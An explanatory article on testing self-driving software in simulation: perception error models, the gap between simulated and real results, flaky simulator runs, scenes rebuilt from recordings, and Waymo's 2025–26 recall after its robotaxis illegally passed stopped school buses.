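Piazzoni and colleagues had already tested the effect of the length of gaps in detection in 2020, using error models set by hand. Apollo followed another car to a red light while the model hid that car for periods averaging up to ten seconds. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the longest gap had a much larger effect than the detection rate, and with short enough gaps Apollo could avoid a collision even at a low detection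 rate.

Short interruptions were more dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. In this test, Apollo detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated them as a new object, much as Uber's software did in Tempe. When this happened in nearly half of the frames, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. In the other test, the car ahead was always in Apollo's path, so Apollo did not have to predict that it would move there.

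For the 2023 experiments, Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate models to Apollo with a front camera, with lidar, and with camera, lidar and radar together. They ran each model 500 times in each of three scenarios and counted the runs in which the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or the other vehicle.

| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian crosses the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
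| slow vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the crossing pedestrian about as often as the others did, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict a collision. Random position errors had made little difference in 2020, possibly because they averaged out to zero, whereas a fitted model can place objects consistently too far away or too far to one side. The scenario with both obstacles was safer than the one with only a pedestrian because the car drove more slowly.

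These results describe a hypothetical car that combines Apollo's software with the nuScenes sensors, so they are not evidence against cameras in general. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that a proper validation would require physical tests.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) compares brief and lasting errors directly, using 18,356 simulated crossings of an intersection where five other cars had the right of way. The researchers chose the errors by hand and set their probability between 1% and 50%. In some runs, the program decided at random in every cycle, about 70 times a second, whether to add an error. In others, it decided once, and the error either lasted for the whole run or did not occur. Compared with runs without added errors, the odds of a collision were 2.3 times as high with the brief errors and 3.9 times as high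 with the lasting ones.

Hiding a car multiplied the odds by 5.2 and adding a phantom car multiplied them by 2.2, but the effect depended on which car the error involved. Hiding the first car or adding a phantom in its place raised the odds sixfold, while doing the same with the third car cut them by three quarters. The ratios therefore apply only to this intersection and this simple controller.

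Nascimento and colleagues also report that the average minimum distance to other cars fell from 8.6 m to 7.0 m, but the added errors cannot explain that result. With one draw per run, an error should have occurred in only about 18% of runs, yet the average over all these runs fell by 1.73 m. To cause that drop, the errors would have had to reduce the distance in the affected runs by about 9.5 m on average, which is more than the original average of 8.6 m. Something else must have differed between the runs with and without added errors. The comparison of brief and lasting errors is more trustworthy because it does not use the runs without added errors.

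### Five AI's comparison with a real detector

Piazzoni and colleagues could not compare their model with Apollo's perception in the same simulated drive. Engineers at Five AI, a British self-driving company, made such a comparison in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* by using simulated lidar throughout. They ran a lidar detector in CARLA and trained a small neural network, called a surrogate, to predict its output. For each road user, the surrogate takes inputs such as position, size and how much of the object is hidden, and returns the probability of a detection and the likely position error.

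In a braking test, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a parked car. The self-driving car braked as hard as it could with both the real detector and the surrogate. With perfect perception, it needed only 9% of its maximum braking. When the engineers shifted objects at random but never hid any, it needed 38%, so a model without misses would have made the test look much safer. On a laptop processor, the surrogate reduced the computing time per frame from 1.64 seconds to 0.09. A graphics card would narrow the difference by speeding up the detector.

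The engineers then used a different detector on the more varied CARLA leaderboard routes.

| Result | Lidar detector | Surrogate | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| average route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The surrogate is far closer to the real detector than perfect perception is, although its collisions were further apart. One reason may be that it treats every frame separately. Its misses still cluster somewhat, because an object's distance and occlusion change slowly, but its output doesn't depend on whether it detected the object in the previous frame.

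The difference in route completion has a clearer cause. The real detector sometimes reported street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner. The surrogate cannot produce false detections because it only alters objects that exist, so a developer who used only the surrogate would have missed this problem. The car even completed more of its routes with the surrogate than with perfect perception, possibly because a car that misses obstacles stops less often. The score with perfect perception is therefore not an upper bound on route completion.

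### Searching for errors that cause a collision

A tester can also use an error model to look for rare failures. Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted one to a camera detector and simulated a car that had to brake behind another. The car never crashed in 10,000 ordinary runs. They then used importance sampling, which makes missed detections more frequent at the distances where they matter and gives each crash less weight to compensate. If the detector misses a car 50% of the time under importance sampling but 2% of the time under the error model, each such miss multiplies the run's weight by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04.

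With this method, 52 of 100 runs ended in a crash, and the estimated probability of a crash was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. That estimate is probably much too low, because the model samples the errors in each frame independently, given facts such as the other car's type, position and occlusion. Its inputs do not include the weather, the time of day or reflections from the road. Innes and Ramamoorthy agree that these also affect detection, and such conditions can cause many misses in a row.

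Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, search for errors that cause a collision but barely lower the dataset score. Their program first hides one vehicle at a time for a whole simulated drive to find which ones matter. It then shortens the time the vehicle is hidden to the minimum that still causes a collision. Finally, it restores random parts of the vehicle's missing track and keeps each change that raises the score without preventing the collision.

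They found such errors for two planners in CARLA. They also proposed averaging the nuScenes score with a term that penalises the longest continuous miss, because a tracker usually removes brief flicker.

*EMPERROR*, by researchers at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, uses a more detailed error model. The model processes all the objects in a scene together with the map, so it can produce false detections and errors that affect a group of objects. For example, it can report the same car twice at different distances, or give a row of parked cars the wrong orientation.

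The model describes each object's error with hidden variables, each with an average and a standard deviation for that scene. The search starts at the averages and changes the variables step by step to bring the planned path closer to another road user. To keep the errors plausible, each variable must stay within a chosen number of standard deviations of its average. The researchers tested a neural planner on nuScenes with models of three camera detectors and counted the scenes in which the planned path led to a collision within three seconds.

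| Detector | Real detector | Error model, no search | Search within 1 standard deviation | Search within 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.4% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| BEVFormer | 3.2% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| StreamPETR | 3.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

For BEVFormer, the widest search raised the collision rate by 85%. Typical errors in the successful attacks were no larger than a real detector's, which supports the claim that they are plausible. But the search picks the most damaging combination of errors, and the results do not show how often a real detector would produce it.

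These collisions are also hypothetical, because the car never drives the planned path. The model does not represent how errors persist from frame to frame either.

### Errors that the model cannot produce

An error model can reproduce only mistakes that appear in its data and that its inputs can distinguish. The 2023 model by Piazzoni and colleagues uses an object's position and visibility but not its type. A deer and a truck with the same position and visibility have the same chance of going undetected, so tests with the model would not reveal that Apollo has particular trouble with deer. The model also has no input for colour, so such tests could not have revealed that a neural network missed traffic cones in front of an orange vehicle. Tests with real or rendered images can reveal these failures before anyone knows to look for them.

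More data would only partly help. A developer would have to record the missing conditions, label them, add them to the model, and refit it whenever the detector changed. False detections are especially difficult because their causes, such as street furniture, are often missing from the list of road users.

If an end-to-end driving model has no object list between the sensors and the steering, there is nowhere to insert the errors. Sadeghi and colleagues exclude end-to-end models for this reason. Some of these models have an internal perception stage, but it can pass on learned numerical features instead of boxes. *EMPERROR* leaves imitating errors in those features to future work. For now, a closed-loop test of an end-to-end model has to supply the model with sensor data.

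## Whether a crash in the simulator would happen on the road

A simulator that supplies the sensor data also supplies the road, the other road users and the car's motion, and any of these can be inaccurate. The resulting difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and on the road is called the reality gap. It can cause a false alarm, where only the simulated car crashes, or hide a hazard, where only the real car would crash.

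| Fault in the simulator | How it can cause a false alarm | How it can hide a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| wrong images or lidar data | the perception model misreads unfamiliar graphics | the data are too clean, so the model misses nothing |
| wrong vehicle physics | the simulated car brakes or turns worse than the real one | it brakes or turns better |
| unrealistic road users | a pedestrian moves into the car's path as no real one would | a pedestrian always moves out of the way |
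| runs that do not repeat | the tester sees one unlucky run | the tester sees one lucky run |

Small errors in the simulator's physics can change whether a crash happens. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h and a pedestrian 22 m ahead, the simulated car brakes at 7 m/s² and stops 1.3 m short of the pedestrian. If the real car can brake at only 6 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h.

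### Separating bad images from bad physics

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced parts of a simulation with real ones to find out which parts made its results differ from real driving. They used a Donkey Car, the small radio-controlled car from the steering replication, with a camera and a depth sensor. Besides full simulation and real driving, they ran two hybrid tests. In a "vehicle-in-the-loop" test, the real car drove across the floor while its software received simulated sensor data. In a mixed-reality test, the software received real sensor data with simulated obstacles added.

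The car had two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network trained on real camera images. The other found obstacles in the depth data and passed them to a separate planner. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and course | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real car and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
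| end-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| separate perception, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| end-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The end-to-end network's simulated failures on the bend were false alarms. They also occurred when the real car drove with simulated images, so the simulator's images caused them rather than its physics.

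The system with separate perception failed four times on the real car, but this hazard did not show up in simulation. When the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so perception had caused the failures. The simulated depth data were apparently too clean to cause the same mistakes. The end-to-end network's failures in the unfamiliar room did not show up in simulation either, probably because the simulator's graphics left out much of what was new about the room.

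The simulator's physics was also wrong. Given the same commands, the simulated car's left-turn radius was 45% smaller than the real car's, and its braking distance was 12% shorter. These errors had little effect on the bend. When the car was given the true obstacle positions, its simulated and real paths differed by only 0.25 m, compared with 1.37 m when it had to detect the obstacles. But the test used a slow model car indoors. Tyres and brakes would matter much more at motorway speed or on a wet road.

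### One warning system in two simulators

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested the same pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The system, PeVi, warns the driver of pedestrians in the car's path but does not brake. The scene was simple, with a straight road, no buildings and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

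A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all collisions or near misses (within 1 m or half a second of a collision). A scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

The totals were almost the same, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other.

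| Violations found in | Also a violation in the other simulator | Pedestrian detected there | No longer a collision or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan (229) | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC (236) | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

There were also 38 scenarios in which PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed them in Pro-SiVIC.

Much of the disagreement between PreScan and Pro-SiVIC came from how the car and the pedestrian moved. Of PreScan's 400 scenarios, 125 were no longer collisions or near misses in Pro-SiVIC, and at least 121 of these had been collisions in PreScan. PeVi never brakes or steers, so it cannot have caused the difference. The two simulators moved the car or the pedestrian differently enough to turn a collision into a miss of more than a metre, from what should have been the same starting positions and speeds. The pedestrians also looked different. PreScan's was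 a man who swung his arms as he ran, and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter.

A developer would have drawn different conclusions from the two simulators. In PreScan, most violations involved a car travelling faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. The only pattern common to both was that every scenario with the car above 72 km/h was a violation.

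Borg and colleagues had no real car for comparison, so they could not tell which simulator was more realistic. They recommend testing in more than one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives a similar example, a lane-keeping test that fails in two simulators and passes in a third. Testers could remove some false alarms by keeping only the failures on which simulators agree. But in Borg and colleagues' study, this would also have discarded 151 of the 229 violations found in PreScan, including any that would happen on the road.

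Simple and detailed simulators also often give different results. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed simulators with fast ones that simplify the physics and supply the true positions of road users. The fast and detailed simulators gave the same result in 62.3% of scenarios for one driving system and 78.5% for another. Nearly all of these matching results were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

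In one set of tests, another car cut in front of the car under test. Six searches that used only the fast simulator, each running about 610 scenarios, found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 scenarios.

Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict where the fast and detailed simulators would agree, and used the detailed one only for the other scenarios. They found about twice as many confirmed failures as they did in the same time with the detailed simulator alone. But in the two cases for which they give figures, 16% to 20% of a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator failed in the detailed one.

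### Runs that do not repeat

Even the same scenario in the same simulator can give different results. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes five CARLA runs that used the same driving software and the same random seed for the traffic but produced two driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine moved the vehicles differently. A test that recorded only whether the car crashed would therefore have given the same result all five times.

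Variation in the sensor data can change the result of a simulated test. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports that the CARLA simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation, and repeats each test five times for this reason. If a detector barely recognises a pedestrian, a slight change in the image could decide whether the car brakes.

A test is flaky if its result can change when the software hasn't. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) studied how often this happens in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), they found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports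 a rate of only 1% to 5%, depending on how failure is defined. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* covers two open-source simulators and five test set-ups, and reports that flaky tests are common.

Repeating each run helps, but can still miss a rare failure. If a car crashes in 20% of runs of a scenario, one run will miss the problem 80% of the time, and five runs will miss it 33% of the time. Chance can also distort comparisons between software versions. Suppose the car crashes in half of all runs, and a developer runs the scenario once before and once after an update that has no effect. The update has a 25% chance of appearing to fix the crash and a 25% chance of appearing to cause one.

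### Which failures a small car reproduced

Before their steering replication, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a physical Donkey Car with its simulated twin in *Mind the Gap!*. They built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the simulated camera to the real camera. They trained each of three steering networks twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones. All six resulting networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

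They then disturbed the camera images during 642 single-lap drives, half of them simulated. Most of the disturbances were ordinary effects, such as noise, blur and fog, and came in 19 types at five strengths. The others were adversarial attacks, which add a pattern calculated to make a particular network steer the wrong way.

| Disturbance | Laps in each world | Failures in simulation | Failures of the physical car |
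|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary effects | 285 | 197 | 206 |
| adversarial attacks | 36 | 32 | 22 |

With the ordinary effects, the simulator mostly erred by missing failures or making them look milder. The simulated car left the track without recovering in 152 laps, and the physical car in 191. The largest difference came from changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, where the simulated car completed 18 of 45 laps without a failure and the physical car completed 7.

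The physical car failed in 25 (29%) of the 86 cases that the simulated car completed without a failure. About 179 of the 197 simulated failures (91%) recurred on the physical track. This count is approximate because the published tables disagree slightly on the number of successful laps. The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because the physical car failed so often that about 72% of the simulated failures would have recurred by chance.

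Adversarial attacks produced false alarms instead. The network Chauffeur failed in 8 of 12 attacks in simulation but in none on the physical track, and no attack had a worse effect on the physical car than on the simulated one. Stocco and colleagues think noise in real images weakens the attack pattern. But the two cars used separately trained networks, so the one trained on real images may have been harder to attack. The cars also drove only one lap for each combination, so chance may explain some of the other differences.

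### The same output for different reasons

Without disturbances, the networks' steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and in the real world, yet the cars followed measurably different paths. Similar outputs are therefore weak evidence that a simulator is realistic. A perception model might also give the right answer in both settings while relying on different parts of the image, such as the lane markings in the real scene and a flaw in the sky in the simulated one. It might then react differently if the scene changed.

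*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference. The researchers used ten image generators to make synthetic versions of 96 real road images, then ran three fixed perception models on the real and synthetic images. One model predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable area and one marked the lane lines.

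To find out which parts of an image a model relies on, a program looks for a small change to the pixels that shifts the model's output by a set amount. The places where the pixels change most are the "decisive evidence". The program averages the changes over a 16 by 16 grid, and the distance between a real and a synthetic image is

D = (1/256) · Σ (Mᵣ − Mₛ)²

where Mᵣ and Mₛ are the values in the same grid cell for the real and synthetic image. If the evidence is in the same places and equally strong, D is 0. In a simplified grid of four cells, suppose the evidence has a value of 0.04 at the lane edge in the real image and 0.04 in the sky in the synthetic one, with 0 elsewhere. D is then (0.04² + 0.04²)/4 = 0.0008, even if the steering angle is identical.

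Safaei and colleagues checked the measure with two altered copies of the steering model. One had learned to use a small patch that they planted in the corner of the image, and the other still used the road. The outputs of both copies agreed equally well with the original model's, but the decisive-evidence distance from the original was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch as for the copy that used the road.

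If matching outputs reliably indicated matching evidence, the distance would be smaller when outputs agreed more, and the rank correlation would be close to −1.

| Perception model | Correlation between output agreement and evidence distance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| steering | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 |
| drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 |
| lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 |

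For the steering model, pairs with closer outputs had slightly less similar evidence. Visual similarity was also a poor guide to the distance. A standard measure of how similar two images look to people correlated with the distance by at most 0.22 in magnitude for any model. On 60 further pairs from other scenes, a simpler measure of visual similarity had a correlation of −0.41 for the drivable-area model but close to zero for the other two.

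These results apply to rather poor synthetic images. Three of the ten generators mostly failed to draw the intended scene, and the outputs for real and synthetic images often differed a lot. For example, the drivable areas had an average overlap of only 0.45. The results might be different for a simulator whose outputs nearly always matched those for real images.

The measure is also uncertain. When Safaei and colleagues used a second method to find the decisive evidence, the two sets of distances had a rank correlation of 0.87 for the drivable area but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. The study included no driving, so it is unknown whether a large distance predicts different behaviour on the road. Safaei and colleagues recommend using the measure to select scenes for a person to check, and say that a small distance does not prove that a simulation is safe to rely on.

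### Simulators built from recorded drives

Many newer simulators use scenes built from camera recordings rather than modelled by artists. A common method, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as many soft, coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes and colours until the rendered views match the recorded ones, and can then render the street from new viewpoints.

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with tests of a full-size car on a real road. A network steered a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a 450 m residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. The researchers rebuilt the street in CARLA and let the same network drive there, first with CARLA's own graphics and then with images from Gaussian splatting.

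| Test | Failed runs | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| real street | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| CARLA's graphics | 3 of 3 | 20% to 23% |
| Gaussian splatting | 0 of 3 | 100% |

With CARLA's graphics, the car left the road twice and hit a parked car once, so a tester would have recorded three false alarms. More realistic images removed them, but the simulated car still did not drive exactly as the real one did. It was outside the expected driving corridor for 67% of its route, by an average of half a metre, which could make the difference between scraping a parked vehicle and missing it. The experiment covered only three runs on one street, and because the real car had no failures, it could not test whether the rebuilt scene would fail to reproduce them.

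A simulation built from a recording looks more realistic, but it can give the tester less control. In an ordinary simulator, a tester can change the weather or make a pedestrian step out. A recording has one kind of weather and light, and shows the street only from near the route that the camera took. If the simulated car swerves, the program has to render views for which it has little data. *Cam2Sim* rebuilds only stationary scenes with parked cars, so it cannot yet test braking for a pedestrian who steps out.

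Physical accuracy is a separate problem, since a realistic image of a wet road doesn't determine how well the simulated tyres grip. *Cam2Sim* uses CARLA to calculate the car's motion. *REAP* (2026), a paper on automated parking, says that self-driving simulators that combine realistic images with accurate physics are still lacking. *Real2Sim* (2026) tries to provide both by adding editing and simulated physics to scenes made with Gaussian splatting.

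Developers are building such simulators too. Waymo researchers built SurfelGAN, which generates realistic sensor data without hand-built scenes. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, presents a faster method in *Instant NuRec* (2026). The method turns a short recording from several cameras into a scene in about 1.5 seconds, while earlier methods usually needed separate tuning for each scene. It stores moving objects separately from the background and works with AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator.

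Generative world models are neural networks that have learned from recordings to produce new sensor data, even for scenes that no camera recorded. *Apollo World* (2026) combines simulated road users that react to the ego vehicle with a generator that produces the sensor data from the layout of the scene or from rendered views of a reconstructed scene.

With reactive traffic, other cars no longer simply repeat their recorded movements. But a generator can draw objects that are missing from the layout or omit objects that are in it. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention such errors as a weakness of neural rendering. If the generator omits a pedestrian, the perception model correctly detects no pedestrian, and the test wrongly counts the crash as a perception error.

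### Using simulated failures as leads

Developers can reply that a simulator does not have to be right every time, because if they check each simulated failure on a test track, a false alarm wastes only some track time. *Mind the Gap!* partly supports this, since about nine in ten simulated failures with ordinary image effects recurred on the physical track. The argument is weaker for a simulator that produces mostly false alarms, as CARLA's own graphics did on the Munich street.

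Checking whether a simulated failure would also happen on the road has to involve real sensors. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest replaying simulated failures in vehicle-in-the-loop or mixed-reality tests. But in their experiment, the end-to-end network's false alarm looked like a real failure in all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs, because the real car was still receiving the simulator's images. Only the mixed-reality test, which used real camera images, showed that the alarm was false.

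A more serious objection is that nobody checks for the hazards that the simulator hides, because a simulated pass gives developers no reason to look. Developers can reduce this problem by also checking some of the passes. Stocco and colleagues selected the passes in which the steering network's uncertainty in simulation exceeded a limit. These were 42 of the 86 passes, and they included 21 of the 25 failures that the simulator had hidden. A random selection of 42 would have included about 12. They set the limit using the same kind of data on which they tested it, and on only one track, so developers should expect somewhat worse results elsewhere.

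Track tests need repeating as well. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, Apollo failed about a quarter of the time. At that rate, a car would get through three runs in a row without failing 42% of the time. A tester would need 11 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

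## What regulators count as a failure: Waymo and stopped school buses

Developers can check a simulated failure on a test track only if their simulation included the situation. One common situation on American roads is a school bus stopped to let children on or off. The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and approaching drivers have to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past buses stopped this way. Waymo reported no collisions, but it still had to answer to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and issued a recall.

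### The recall and the query

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident that started the investigation. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. The agency had only this one report, but it thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

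In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove on. The school district, Austin ISD, described this case in its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), and demanded that the company stop driving during school travel hours. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

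Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to go to a garage, because Waymo had already updated their software between 5 and 17 November.

The district's letter says that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had written that updates were in place. The last violation was on 14 November, so some of those five cars may still have been running the old software. That possibility weakens the evidence against the update.

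The later violations are harder to excuse. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. It also describes a four-hour test with seven buses and two Waymo cars, after which there were more violations.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Both that figure and the recall's 3,067 are fleet counts, not counts of cars that passed a bus. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, quoting the filing, that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential.

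The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the update was longer. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six, the monthly rate would have halved. But that would not be an adequate remedy, because the cars are supposed to stop every time.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires a record of the violation. The safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that violations can go unseen where buses have no enforcement cameras.

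### Three explanations for passing a bus

Waymo gives its main explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it filed for the recall. Its software is designed not to block priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way.

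This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. The problem began with a software release on 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Since the November update, the cars prioritise staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way.

According to this account, the fault was in prediction and in how the cars prioritised two rules. The cars were already stopping for the bus, so their perception system had probably recognised it. The detector could have scored perfectly on every frame of a dataset test.

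Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, but schools counted more violations. Besides Austin's 19, schools in Atlanta reported nine since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), though *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, gives six. Some of these violations may have had another cause.

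Perception may have contributed in Atlanta. Waymo said the car there could not see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign (Korosec, 2025, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*). This is plausible at first, since the car came from the right and the stop arm was on the left. But it does not explain why the car went around the front of a bus that was letting children off.

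Waymo also told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" with the school district (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). This suggests, but doesn't prove, that recognising the lights was a problem in Austin too.

A third case involved a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

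| Explanation | Incidents that it may explain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| software thought it was blocking a priority vehicle | 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Waymo's finding |
| car could not see the lights or stop sign | Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Waymo's statement |
| remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Austin, 12 January 2026 | NTSB has not yet determined the cause |
| unknown | most of the incidents after 17 November 2025 | NHTSA is investigating |

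The January case would be especially hard to reproduce in a simulator. The car's software stopped the car and asked for help, as a cautious designer might want. A closed-loop test would expose the problem only if it included the remote assistant and allowed the assistant to give wrong answers.

### A violation without a crash

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter with questions for Waymo, NHTSA defines the behaviour under investigation to include passing a school bus at any time while the stop arm is extended. NHTSA asks separately whether the car hit anyone.

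A tester could write the same requirement in the notation of the emergency-brake study:

G(stop arm extended → car does not pass the bus)

The next table compares a test of this rule with one that counts only collisions.

| What happens in the simulation | Collision test | School-bus test |
|---|---|---|
| no school bus appears | pass | pass |
| car waits until the arm folds in | pass | pass |
| car stops, then passes the bus on a clear road | pass | fail |
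| car passes the bus and hits a child who steps out | fail | fail |

Waymo's cars did what the third row describes. The first row shows that a test with the right rule cannot catch this failure if none of its scenarios contains a school bus. CARLA's leaderboard penalises running a red light or stop sign, but not passing a stopped school bus.

According to Waymo's recall report, the cars could still detect pedestrians and avoid collisions while driving past a bus. That reduces the danger but does not remove it, because a bus can hide a child from every sensor on the car. A car passing at 25 km/h needs 6.9 m to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier dry-road example. If a child steps out from in front of the bus when the car is 5 m away, the car hits the child at about 19 km/h, even if the perception model detects the child in the first frame where the child is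 visible.

Waymo also told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. Even if that is right, the figure covers driving in general. Koopman objects that Waymo did not claim in its statement that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo did consider how often human drivers illegally pass buses before it decided on the recall, and the five other vehicles in the January incident suggest that human drivers do this often. But passing a stopped bus breaks Texas law even if other drivers do it too.

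Regulators have since acted on other violations without waiting for a crash. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of the company's cars drove into construction zones and another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. It reported no collisions from the closed-lane problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871.

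### Whether Waymo had simulated it

Waymo has not said publicly whether it had simulated stopped school buses. The recall report says the November update went out after "successful validation", but it doesn't describe the tests. In its letter, NHTSA asked for every test and simulation related to the behaviour, with the measures used and the results.

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented a new simulator, the Waymo World Model, as a way to prepare its software for rare and complex scenarios. When Transport Topics asked whether the company had run simulations of stopped school buses, a spokesperson declined to comment but said that the model "can simulate virtually any scene". This does not show that Waymo had used it to simulate stopped school buses.

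Whatever tests Waymo ran before the August release did not keep the fault out of it. They may have left out stopped school buses, or included them without the circumstances that led the software to treat the car as being in the way. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, after noticing that the company's cars were passing buses more often on real roads.

Adding some school buses to the tests might not have been enough to reveal the failure. Waymo told the US Senate that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, according to *Senators grill Waymo and Tesla over robotaxi safety, liability, and China*. If a car wrongly passes the bus in one encounter out of 1,000, a tester has to simulate about 3,000 random encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

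Covering every combination is no easier. Eight features of the scene with four possible values each, such as the car's direction of approach and the pattern of the lights, give 65,536 combinations. At half an hour per simulation, as in Ul Haq and colleagues' experiments, running them one after another would take more than three and a half years. Those experiments covered only every pair of values, which requires far fewer scenarios but can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

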